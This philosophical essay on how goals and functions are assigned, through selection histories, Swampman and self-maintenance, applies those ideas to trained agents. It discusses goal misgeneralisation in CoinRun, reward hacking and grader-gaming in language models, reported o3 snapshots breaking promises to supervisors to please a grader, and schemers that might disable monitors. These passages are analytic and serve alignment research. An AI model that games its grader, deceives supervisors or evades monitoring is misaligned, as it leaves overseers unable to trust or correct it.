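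Some defenders of teleosemantics agree with Fodor about frogs. Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett sees no problem with such indeterminacy.

Neander's answer is better for predicting what the frog will do, since it snaps at beads as well as flies, while Millikan's is better for explaining why there are frogs that snap. The two answers conflict only if the state can have just one content.

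### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

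The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ignored the coin, but still dodged enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the new agents behaved the same way.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them while moving right. A later paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reports that its own agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that its agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It didn't seek out the coin, and kept moving right after passing it.

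Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

In every successful run of the original training, the agent ran right, touched the coin, earned the reward and ended up beside the wall. Sober's distinction lets us set aside the wall, because being next to it never earned the agent anything. The other three are harder to separate because each caused the next, like the effects of the antelope's gene. Running right brought the agent to the coin, touching the coin earned the reward, and the reward changed the weights.

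On Millikan's theory, the function of running right depends on why it succeeded in the cases that led training to preserve it. It succeeded because there was a coin at the right-hand end, so its function is to get the agent to the coin. When the agent runs past the coin, the disposition fails to perform its function, even though nothing inside the agent is broken. Healthy lungs fail under water in the same way, because a condition on which their past success depended is missing.

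Neander's theory is about perception, not goals, but it suggests a different conclusion. If the agent never reacted to coins, training can't have favoured it for doing so. Training can only have favoured responses the agent already had, such as jumping at obstacles and moving right when the way was clear. The agent responds the same way in the test levels, so it isn't making a mistake.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent in this run as competently pursuing a different goal. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and contrast it with capability failures, in which an agent in new conditions does nothing sensible. In their terms, getting the coin is the *intended objective*, and moving right is the *behavioural objective*, the one the agent appears to pursue.

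These descriptions help us predict different things. If running right has the function of reaching coins, we can expect it to weaken when the agent trains on levels where it no longer leads to coins. The result with 2% of levels fits this. But without further training, calling the run a failure barely helps us predict what the agent will do next, since falling into the lava would be a failure too. Saying that the agent's goal is to move right lets us predict that it will find its way round an unfamiliar obstacle and leave the coin behind.

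### Which other goal

Because the wall was always at the right-hand end, an agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have behaved exactly like one whose goal was to move right. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and in a test with 950 images they didn't noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. If the actor had been pursuing whatever the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

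In Millikan's terms, the consumer of the critic's estimates is the training algorithm, which uses them to adjust the actor. The actor doesn't use them when it selects an action. So we can't tell what the agent is pursuing just from the fact that part of the network assigns high values to something. We also need to know what uses those values.

A second experiment comes close to Fodor's original problem. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, and the reward function didn't favour either. Nobody could have predicted the result from the reward function and the mazes alone.

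There can be a fact about whether training favoured the agent for reaching yellow things or for reaching lines, even though the reward function doesn't contain that fact. Fodor might deny this, but the training history includes how the agent worked as well as what earned reward. Suppose that during training the agent would have moved differently if the line had been red, but not if it had been a yellow gem. Then its sensitivity to yellow helped it to earn reward, while the shape made no difference, just as the colour of the balls made no difference in Sober's toy.

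An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In a third experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key increased its reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

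It is natural to say that this agent wanted keys, but a system can behave as if it had a goal without having one. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ (tau). One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function *R*:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here η(*R*) is how probable each reward function is before anyone has seen the path, and p(τ | *R*) is how probable the path would be for an agent that pursued *R*. The other explanation treats the system as a *device* that follows some fixed rule *d* for reacting to what is in front of it:

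$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable on the first explanation than on the second. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. When a path led straight to the goal's old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When a path wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674.

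The test gives sensible answers on the grid, but the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and they didn't carry it out for CoinRun. A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" might explain much of what the CoinRun agent does. If that is all it has learned, its tendency to run right may be no more a goal than our tendency to blink. Even a good score on the test would show only that the agent's behaviour is easier to explain by a goal than by a simple rule.

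### Turner's argument about reward

The CoinRun agent doesn't seem to be pursuing reward, because it misses a reward of 10 whenever it runs past the coin. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't generally expect trained agents to seek reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

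Turner asks us to imagine eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends." Learning would strengthen a desire for reward only if you had been thinking about reward when you decided to go.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later it becomes clever enough to understand what the button does, and it could press the button itself. Turner thinks it would have no motive to press it, since all its plans are about rubbish. It might even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press the button again instead of picking up rubbish.

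One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals whose main aim is to do that. He also says that if an agent gets reward only by reaching a certain goal, and that goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

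This second reply conflates what Sober distinguished. The goal might happen to be red even if its redness didn't help the agent find it. But Turner doesn't need the claim about red objects. Reaching the goal did help cause the reward, so the history of selection gives us as much reason to expect the agent to aim at the goal as at the reward.

Turner's argument is weaker where he asks why an agent in the early stages of training would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it is in. If it trains in a single room, there may be no reason. But if it trains on thousands of different tasks, the colour of the walls will vary, while every task will still have a reward. A habit of working out what earns reward would help with all of these tasks, whereas a habit of looking for rubbish would help with only a few. Turner mentions this possibility, though he adds that aiming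 at the rewarded activities would work just as well.

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that this doesn't show that agents must end up pursuing reward, because the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in real life. If those conditions did hold, people would be compelled to travel across the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. But people can decline to try it, and then their brains never learn how rewarding it is.

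### Reward hacking in language models

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on a huge amount of existing text. Companies then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, for instance on coding tasks that an automatic *grader* scores. The models often cheat on these tasks. A model asked to write a function that sorts lists might instead write code that stores the right answers to the grader's tests. People call this *reward hacking*, and many have taken it as evidence that Turner was wrong.

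In a later reply, published under his pen name TurnTrout, Turner says the term covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as storing the answers to the tests. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner says almost all known cases are specification gaming, which his essay wasn't about.

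Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his account, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model can choose its actions to get reward without tampering with its reward function, and Turner admits that we don't know how to test for this reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it might want reward as a means to something else.

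On LessWrong, where Turner also posted *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubts that his distinction is a natural one. Another suggests drawing the whole causal chain and asking which part the model is aiming at. This seems right. Working code makes the tests pass, passing tests lead to a high score, and the score changes the weights. A model that stores the answers passes the tests without working code, and one that rewrites the scoring program gets a high score without working code or passing tests. As with the frog, we can't tell from the system's past success which link in the chain it is aiming at.

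*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the problem more general. The model in its title is a way of predicting an AI's motives. It asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training preserve those same patterns. Several very different motives pass this test:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or wants to survive training, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as power, and plays along so that it will still be around to get it.
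- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that happened to work in training, such as making tests pass or flattering the user.

All three would cheat on a coding test if cheating earned reward, but they might behave very differently after training. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would probably be less able to pursue such unfamiliar strategies. The post says its model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection.

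This uncertainty differs from the one about the frog. Everyone agrees about how the frog's detector works, and the dispute is over how to describe it. A schemer and a kludge would work differently inside, even if they behaved identically in training, so there is a fact about which of them we have. *From personas to intentions: towards a science of motivations* argues that to tell such motives apart, researchers should look inside the model or put it in situations where the motives lead to different actions. The permeable wall created such a situation in CoinRun.

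### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised such a test for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They count a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measured this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changed too.

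Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used training because a model might disbelieve the same claims in its instructions or realise it was being tested. In one transcript, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

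Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran about 300 trials for each condition, on two snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
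| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it didn't just have a habit of finishing tasks at any cost. In both conditions, it usually did the opposite of what the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted, so it wasn't simply following the leadership either.

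The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention a grader, its choices changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so we can't infer from these results how often the released model would do the same.

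The late snapshot's behavior is better evidence of a goal than anything in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent ran right whether or not there was a coin ahead of it, but the late snapshot acted differently depending on what it believed would satisfy the grader. A thirsty person similarly goes to the fridge or the tap depending on where she thinks there is something to drink. The snapshot's belief seems to have combined with something that works like a desire for the grader's approval.

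Another possible reading of the result is that the late snapshot took the grader's preferences as the best evidence about how it ought to behave. De Font Reaulx proposes in a set of slides that a learner can treat rewards as evidence about what is valuable, instead of as the thing to pursue. A student who rewrites her essay after learning what the examiner likes may want a high mark, but she may also think the examiner knows what makes a good essay. This reading is hard to rule out, although the documents made clear to the snapshot that the people in charge of OpenAI wanted something else.

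Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their experiment also doesn't meet the conditions Turner set in his reply. He predicted that nobody would find a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning that, more than 70% of the time and across many kinds of task, chooses reward without completing the task, and that also tries to interfere with the reward itself. The late snapshot broke its promise to complete the task, and it didn't interfere with the grader. Another o3 snapshot came closer. When a user asked it for an odd number, it saw data suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones and disregarded the user's request. The researchers say they chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

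Still, Turner's original reason for doubting that agents would seek reward now looks weaker for language models. He had assumed that an agent would already have other aims by the time it learned what reward was. He now accepts that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still expects that it won't arise spontaneously. The o3 results fit this revised view better than his earlier one, if we count seeking the grader's approval as a step towards seeking reward.

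Training a model to reward hack also seems to make its behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to reward hack. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted their behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in the reward-hacking version.

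They also cite research by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, who found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable partly prevented this. The model could still earn reward by cheating, but cheating no longer went against its instructions. What the agent learned from a reward depended on more than which actions earned it, as with the yellow gem.

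## Whether training history or present structure fixes a goal

The robot at the fork has a single weight, which reached 0.88 after two rewarded moves to the right. Suppose a programmer gives a second robot a random weight and happens to get 0.88 as well. Both robots go right 71% of the time, and no test of their behavior could tell them apart. On Millikan's theory, though, only the first robot's disposition to go right has a function, because the second robot has never been rewarded for going right.

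It's easy to get this coincidence with one weight. Philosophers have mostly argued about a far less likely one.

### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by pure coincidence, the tree turns into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and that the sounds Swampman made didn't mean anything.

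Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, and she too denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with what was missing from Swampman's own life, while she was more concerned with his lack of ancestors. Swampman's heart isn't a copy of hearts that pumped blood, so pumping isn't its function. Likewise, nothing in his brain has the function of forming beliefs. Millikan says that thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for cannibals. So nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, and she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore doesn't think at all.

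Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong with us in any *real kind*, so the dispute is about more than how to use the word "think". A real kind is a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about other frogs, because frogs get their genes by copying and selection weeds out harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman are alike for a good reason, because they have the same inner constitution. You and Davidson are alike because you are both human. But nothing similar connects you with Swampman, so human psychology doesn't cover him. He probably salivates, as humans do, but we can infer this only because we have stipulated that he is like Davidson.

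Shea raises the difficulty that some generalisations about humans do cover Swampman. If he stepped off a cliff, he would fall just as Davidson would. Shea says Millikan hasn't explained why generalisations about beliefs should depend on history when generalisations about falling don't.

Shea still accepts her verdict for simple systems, but for a different reason. He imagines two machines, each assembled by chance. One reliably catches moving objects, while the other reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so the objects glance off its hand. Nobody built the second machine to catch things, and it has never gained anything by catching them, so we could equally well say that it keeps missing or that it keeps succeeding at making them glance off. If a fault made the first machine behave like the second, we couldn't say whether it had started to fail or had acquired a new aim.

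On Shea's theory, a machine like this begins to acquire functions once the results of what it does teach it something or help it to persist. After feedback has fine-tuned its reach, a miss counts as a failure. Shea also allows that Swampman, unlike the machine, might have thoughts from the first moment, because he would be conscious or have much more sophisticated cognition. Shea's theory is easier to accept than one on which only evolution can supply functions, which implies that Swampman could learn from experience for fifty years and still have no thoughts. Butlin holds that agency requires a history of learning, so he accepts that Swampman would not *immediately* be an agent.

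Papineau, like Millikan, compares teleosemantics with the claim that water is H₂O, and argues that the theory only has to fit what actually exists. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, replies to Millikan and others that even an outlandish thought experiment can inform science if we treat it as an illustration of how scientists reason rather than as an example of a scientific kind. Whoever is right about people, Papineau's defence helps less with software, because networks with the same structure and different histories are easy to make.

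### Copied, frozen and imitated networks

A company can copy a trained network's weights onto a thousand machines, although only the original went through training. The copied weights pass Millikan's test for copying, since they would have been different if the original's had been. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, explains that functions based on copying depend on the earlier items and on the circumstances in which some copies survived and others didn't. So each copy's history includes the original's training.

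Suppose the agent that learned to go through the right door earned more reward than other agents, and the company copies it for that reason. Each copy's disposition to go right then has the function of reaching the lever's reward, even if nobody ever switches that copy on. Millikan's definition fits the copies better than the original, because their weights were copied and so can have direct proper functions, while the original's weights could have only derived ones.

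Copying doesn't give a function to everything it preserves. If the original pauses in front of each door for no reason, all thousand copies will pause too, but the pause is a side effect, like the heart's thumping. But copying can create a function that training didn't. Suppose a company trains fifty game-playing networks and copies the one whose clumsy falls make viewers laugh. In the copies, falling clumsily has the function of making viewers laugh, although training never favoured it for that.

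Developers often stop adjusting a network's weights once it performs well enough, and then use the fixed policy. Butlin prefers to define an agent as something that performs actions, and an action as an output that results from the right kind of learning. A network then becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after training stops. This seems right, since a woman who could no longer form new habits might still put the kettle on because she wants tea. If being an agent instead meant being able to learn in the right way, a network would be an agent before it had learned anything and stop being one when its weights were frozen.

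Butlin considers explaining actions by what happens just before them, such as reasoning, which would make a long history unnecessary. He objects that this approach couldn't distinguish the image classifier AlexNet from the game-playing program DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His objection again relies on the impression that only DQN is an agent.

Butlin also denies that a network trained to imitate an agent would be an agent, which is harder to accept. If we know what a trained agent does in every state, we can use each state and its action as a labelled example to train a second network. For the agent in the hallway, the examples would be "in the hallway, take the right door" and "in the room, pull the lever". The second network might learn to behave exactly like the first, but Butlin distinguishes them by how they learned. The first learned to go right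 because of the reward behind the door, and would have learned to go left if the lever had given nothing. The imitator would have learned to go right from the same examples whether or not the lever worked.

But a file copy didn't learn from the lever either. Both it and the imitator behave as they do because another network learned. Butlin doesn't discuss file copies, so it isn't clear whether he would count them as agents. He could say that a file copy has the same weights that the reward shaped, whereas the imitator got its weights from a process that ignored consequences. Their histories do differ, but with a small enough network both processes could produce identical weights.

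On Millikan's theory, imitation can pass on functions, as it does when a sea otter pup learns its mother's diet. If engineers chose to imitate the first agent because it earned a lot of reward, the imitator moves right partly because moving right led to reward, so its disposition to move right has the function of getting reward. Butlin could accept this, since having functions isn't enough for having a goal. But he would still have to say that two frozen networks could have identical weights while only one of them had a goal.

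Real imitators seldom match the original so exactly. Their training examples cover only recorded states, so the two networks may behave differently in a room the examples leave out. A network's training history is therefore useful, but only as evidence of how the network works now.

### Describing a thing as optimised

Some AI alignment researchers have looked for an account of function that doesn't depend on history. John Wentworth, Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen (2024) discuss one in *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Kumar says that evolution explains how a heart came to have its function, but he wants to know what about the heart itself gives it that function. A swamp heart pumps too, and he thinks anyone who denies it a function has missed the point of caring about functions.

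Wentworth suggests that many kinds of alien mind would look at a jigsaw puzzle and think the pieces were supposed to fit together. Petersen asks him to imagine someone who spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Petersen thinks these pieces are supposed to fit only because someone intends them to. Wentworth answers that if the same pieces had washed up in a pile by chance, the pile would still have the function of fitting together, because it would look just like something someone had optimised to fit. If the pieces were further apart, the coincidence would be less striking, and eventually they would look like any other driftwood.

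Wentworth makes this more precise using the length of computer programs. A program can print a million zeros without containing a million zeros, so it describes them briefly. Sometimes the shortest program that generates some data has this form:

$$\arg\max_x\ \text{objective}(x)\quad\text{subject to constraints}(x)$$

A program can generate data by choosing, from every *x* that satisfies a set of constraints, the one that scores highest on an objective. If a program of this form is much shorter than any program of another form, Wentworth says that the data is well modelled as having been optimised for that objective.

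Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of 1,000 junctions in a building. A list of its turns takes 1,000 bits. But if it always takes the turn that brings it closer to the fire exit, and we already have a plan of the building, we could instead use a program that picks the turn with the shortest remaining distance. If the program takes 200 bits, and we need 10 more to say which of about 1,000 places is the exit, the total is 210. There are only 2²¹⁰ descriptions of that length, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of turns, so a robot that turned at random would almost never have such a short description.

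A short description isn't enough if it doesn't mention an objective. If the robot turned right at every junction, "always turn right" might describe its behavior in 20 bits. Mentioning the exit would only make the description longer, even if turning right always led there.

Optimised systems usually aren't perfect, so Wentworth suggests *quantilisation* as a better model than strict maximisation. Roughly, this means choosing at random among the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the best. The description of the robot can also stay short if the robot makes a few mistakes. If it took the wrong turn at 50 junctions, listing them would take about 280 bits, bringing the total to about 490, less than half of the original 1,000.

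Wentworth's own example is a neural network trained to play Go. We could send someone the number of layers and nodes and the score that training improved, instead of all the weights. The recipient could repeat the training, but would get different weights, because training starts from random numbers. We would therefore also need to send a correction, and no program could shorten the random part of it. Petersen agrees that the whole message would still plausibly be shorter than the list of weights.

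However, a short description of a network's weights may mention a different objective from a short description of its behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, "train this network to touch the coin" would help someone recover the weights, while "get past obstacles and move right" would help them predict its moves. To apply Wentworth's proposal, we have to decide whether we want to describe the weights or the behaviour.

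### Background knowledge and mistakes

Petersen worries that the shortest description of anything, including a rock, might be the initial state of the universe plus the laws of nature. Wentworth points out that physicists can write those laws as an optimisation, in which objects take the path that minimises a quantity called action. He avoids saying that every rock has a purpose by asking how much further an objective shortens the description, given what we already know.

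As Petersen objects, this makes a thing's function depend on what somebody knows. Suppose we didn't have the building's plan, and describing it took 3,000 bits. A description of the robot that mentioned the exit would then take 3,210 bits, which is longer than the list of the robot's turns. So the same robot would be optimised for reaching the exit only relative to the knowledge of someone who had the plan.

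Wentworth accepts this dependence on background knowledge, and Kumar likes it because once we specify that knowledge, which patterns are there is an objective question. Petersen describes the result as less objective than a deep fact about the thing, but less subjective than a function it has just because someone thinks so. This seems a milder dependence than a hammer's because, given the building's plan, the short description of the robot exists whether or not anyone has thought of it.

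Petersen's other doubt is more serious. He distinguishes saying that a heart is well modelled as the result of optimisation from saying that it's *supposed* to pump blood. He wants to be able to say that a network was optimised for something but isn't always good at it. Kumar suggests that when something works for purposes we care about, it's supposed to go on working. But the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, Wentworth's example, presumably has a function too, and we don't want it to go on working.

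Wentworth's proposal can allow for occasional mistakes, because the robot's 50 wrong turns are exceptions to a rule it follows at the other 950 junctions. But if a wiring fault makes it take the wrong turn every time, the shortest description is that it maximises its distance from the exit, so it counts as perfectly optimised for staying in the building. Shea's machines raised the same problem. Someone looking for the robot in a fire should expect it to move away from the exit, but a mechanic repairing it needs to know that it used to head towards the exit, or that its makers meant it to.

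### Demski's two kinds of optimisation

The alignment researcher Abram Demski applies a similar idea to meaning. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he proposes that something means what it has been optimised to reflect. For example, a surveyor keeps redrawing a map until it matches the coast, so the map represents the coast. The coast doesn't represent the map, even though it matches it just as well, because nobody has adjusted the coast to fit the map.

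Lies are a problem for this proposal. Someone who says "the sun is green today" hasn't tried to make the sentence match the sun, yet the sentence clearly still means that the sun is green today. Demski answers that a whole community of speakers optimises the meanings of words, by correcting people who misuse them and discouraging lies.

Unlike many defenders of teleosemantics, Demski doesn't require the optimisation to begin with biological evolution. He calls a thing *historically optimised* if some process optimised it, and *structurally optimised* if we can predict many of its features by supposing that they serve some purpose well. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, but not historically. Demski thinks we can base meaning on either notion, but that each has a drawback.

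If present structure fixes meaning, some accidents will have meaning. There is so much gas in the universe that somewhere its atoms must briefly spell out "1+1=2". One could object that gas in general is nothing like a meaningful message, so expecting one would be a bad prediction. Demski thinks this objection probably doesn't help, because the prediction would be right about that patch of gas at that moment, but he isn't sure we should consider the patch in isolation.

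A commenter on Demski's post suggests that the gas lacks meaning because no mechanism produced the pattern for another mechanism to use. Swampman has both kinds of mechanism, so his thoughts could have meaning even without a history. The commenter admits that without history, several answers about which mechanism a state is for might be equally good. Petersen comments that a theory without history would be great, since nobody likes the verdict on Swampman, but that it has proved difficult to explain what a thing is supposed to do from its structure alone.

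If we choose history instead, Swampman's thoughts have no meaning at first. Demski is mostly willing to accept this, because such a miracle doesn't matter for AI safety. He adds that the thoughts might soon acquire meaning, because Swampman's brain will start to optimise them, correcting them as he looks around. A frozen network that came about by chance couldn't acquire functions for its weights in this way, since they never change. But it might revise its estimate of where it is as it moves through a maze, and that estimate might come to have meaning.

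### Weights without a training record

Suppose an engineer buys a network from a bankrupt company that has lost all records of the network's training. She can run it, test it in new conditions and examine its weights.

If Wentworth's proposal is right, nothing about the network's goals is in principle hidden from an investigator. She has to look for an objective that lets her describe the network much more briefly than she could without one. The training record would be useful only for suggesting objectives to try. In practice, she could never be sure she had found the best description, because no general method can find the shortest program for any given data.

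On Millikan's theory, the engineer can treat the weights as evidence of the network's history. A network that plays Go well almost certainly didn't come about by chance, so something must have selected it for playing well. But different histories can produce the same weights. Suppose a network that plays CoinRun always runs to the right. The company might have produced it by rewarding it for touching the coin or by rewarding it for touching the wall. Running past a coin to the wall is a failure if the reward was for the coin, but a success if it was for the wall. The engineer can't tell from the weights which reward the company used, but she can move the coin and see that the agent leaves it behind.

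On Butlin's view, she may not even be able to tell whether the network is an agent, because the company might have trained it to imitate one. Her predictions would be the same either way, since an agent and an imitator with the same frozen weights would respond identically to every test.

It's harder for the engineer to say what the states inside the network represent. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen (2025) complain that most work on interpreting networks fails to deal with misrepresentation, a standard difficulty for accounts of representation. Suppose she finds a state that becomes active when either a coin or a yellow gem is on the screen. As with the frog's response to a bead, the state might be wrong about the gem, or it might represent yellow things and be right both times. For Millikan, the answer depends on how the state helped its consumers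 during training. Without the training record, the engineer can still discover what activates the state and how it affects the agent's moves. She could then predict that the agent will run towards the gem, but she couldn't say whether it would be making a mistake.

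## Purposes grounded in self-maintenance

Swampman's heart has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory it has no function. On the *organisational account*, the main rival to theories based on selection, it does have one, because it keeps Swampman alive and would die with him if it stopped pumping. On this account, purposes belong to systems whose own activity keeps them in existence, however those systems came about.

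Defenders of this account trace it to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). *Teleology and the Organism* (Gambarotto and Nahas, 2022) sets out his reasoning. If we found a regular hexagon in the sand of an apparently deserted island, we would conclude that someone had drawn it, and we would explain it by that person's purpose. A tree is different because it is "cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees, it makes itself grow, and its parts keep one another alive. The leaves, for example, feed the branches that hold them up to the light.

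Kant set two conditions for what he called a *natural purpose*. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. He needed the second condition because a clock meets the first. The clockmaker shapes each wheel to fit a plan, but one wheel doesn't produce another, and a clock doesn't repair itself or make more clocks.

Kant could conceive of a purpose only as somebody's intention, and he wanted to keep God out of natural science, so he didn't conclude that trees really have purposes. He said that we have to study organisms as if someone had designed them, without claiming that design explains them. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that the organisational account breaks with him here. Kant thought that parts could organise themselves only if an idea of the whole guided them, whereas the organisational account relies only on what the parts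 do to one another.

### How an organism maintains itself

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, distinguish processes from constraints. A *constraint* influences a process but is not changed by it. For example, a pipe directs the flow of water, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up.

An organism's constraints depend on the processes they channel, whereas the pipe doesn't need the water that flows through it. The heart drives blood to the diaphragm, the muscle that draws air into the lungs. The air supplies oxygen, without which the heart muscle would soon die. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence *closure of constraints*. Each constraint in the network depends on at least one of the others for its production or upkeep, and helps maintain others. The organism still takes in food and air from outside.

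They derive purposes, norms and functions from closure in three steps:

1. An organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions that it needs in order to exist. Maintaining those conditions is its goal.
2. If the organism didn't behave in certain ways, it would cease to exist. What it must do to persist is the norm for its behaviour.
3. Each constraint that belongs to the network has the function of making its particular contribution.

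The norms can be specific. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the heart's function is to pump at a certain rate, because the other organs rely on that rate. A heart that beats too slowly is therefore failing at its function even while the organism is alive.

A knife also has a purpose, but Mossio and Bich call that purpose extrinsic because the knife is for cutting, not for keeping itself in existence. They also say that not every natural cycle has a purpose. The water cycle keeps rivers flowing, but a river's course depends on the slope of the ground, which the cycle didn't produce. Rivers deepen their beds, but the cycle would continue if they didn't.

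A candle flame is a harder case. It keeps itself hot enough to burn, turns wax into vapour that feeds it, and draws in fresh oxygen. Some theorists say that it maintains itself, while others say that outside conditions wholly determine what it does. Mossio and Bich leave this open, but accept that if the flame does maintain itself, it has a minimal purpose of its own. Terrence Deacon excludes flames by requiring at least two such processes, each of which prevents the other from running down, as Nahas and Sachs explain in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*

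García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that theories of this kind still attribute purposes to things that have none. His example is autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that same reaction. He says that this meets the definition of autopoiesis, an older theory of self-producing systems, although it has no purpose. Mossio and Bich could reply that closure requires several constraints that depend on one another, and that a chemical network complex enough to achieve it would be nearly alive.

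His other complaint, that organisational accounts can't specify norms, seems more serious. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses a rare kind of butterfly that is male on one side and female on the other. Such a butterfly might fly and feed well. If its norms come only from what it must do to persist, nothing has gone wrong with it, but a biologist would probably say that it developed abnormally.

Mossio and Bich object to theories that base purposes on selection. They think natural selection can't be the basic source of purposes because it presupposes them, since it needs organisms that already stay alive long enough to reproduce. But natural selection could need self-maintaining organisms without needing them to have purposes. It may not even need organisms. Mark Bedau has argued that some simple crystals can reproduce, vary and pass on their features, which would be enough for natural selection.

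### Reward without survival

When the agent in the hallway pulls the lever, the reward doesn't power or repair the computer that runs the agent. When the CoinRun character falls into lava, the program keeps running and loads another level. A chess program that loses every game lasts as long as one that wins.

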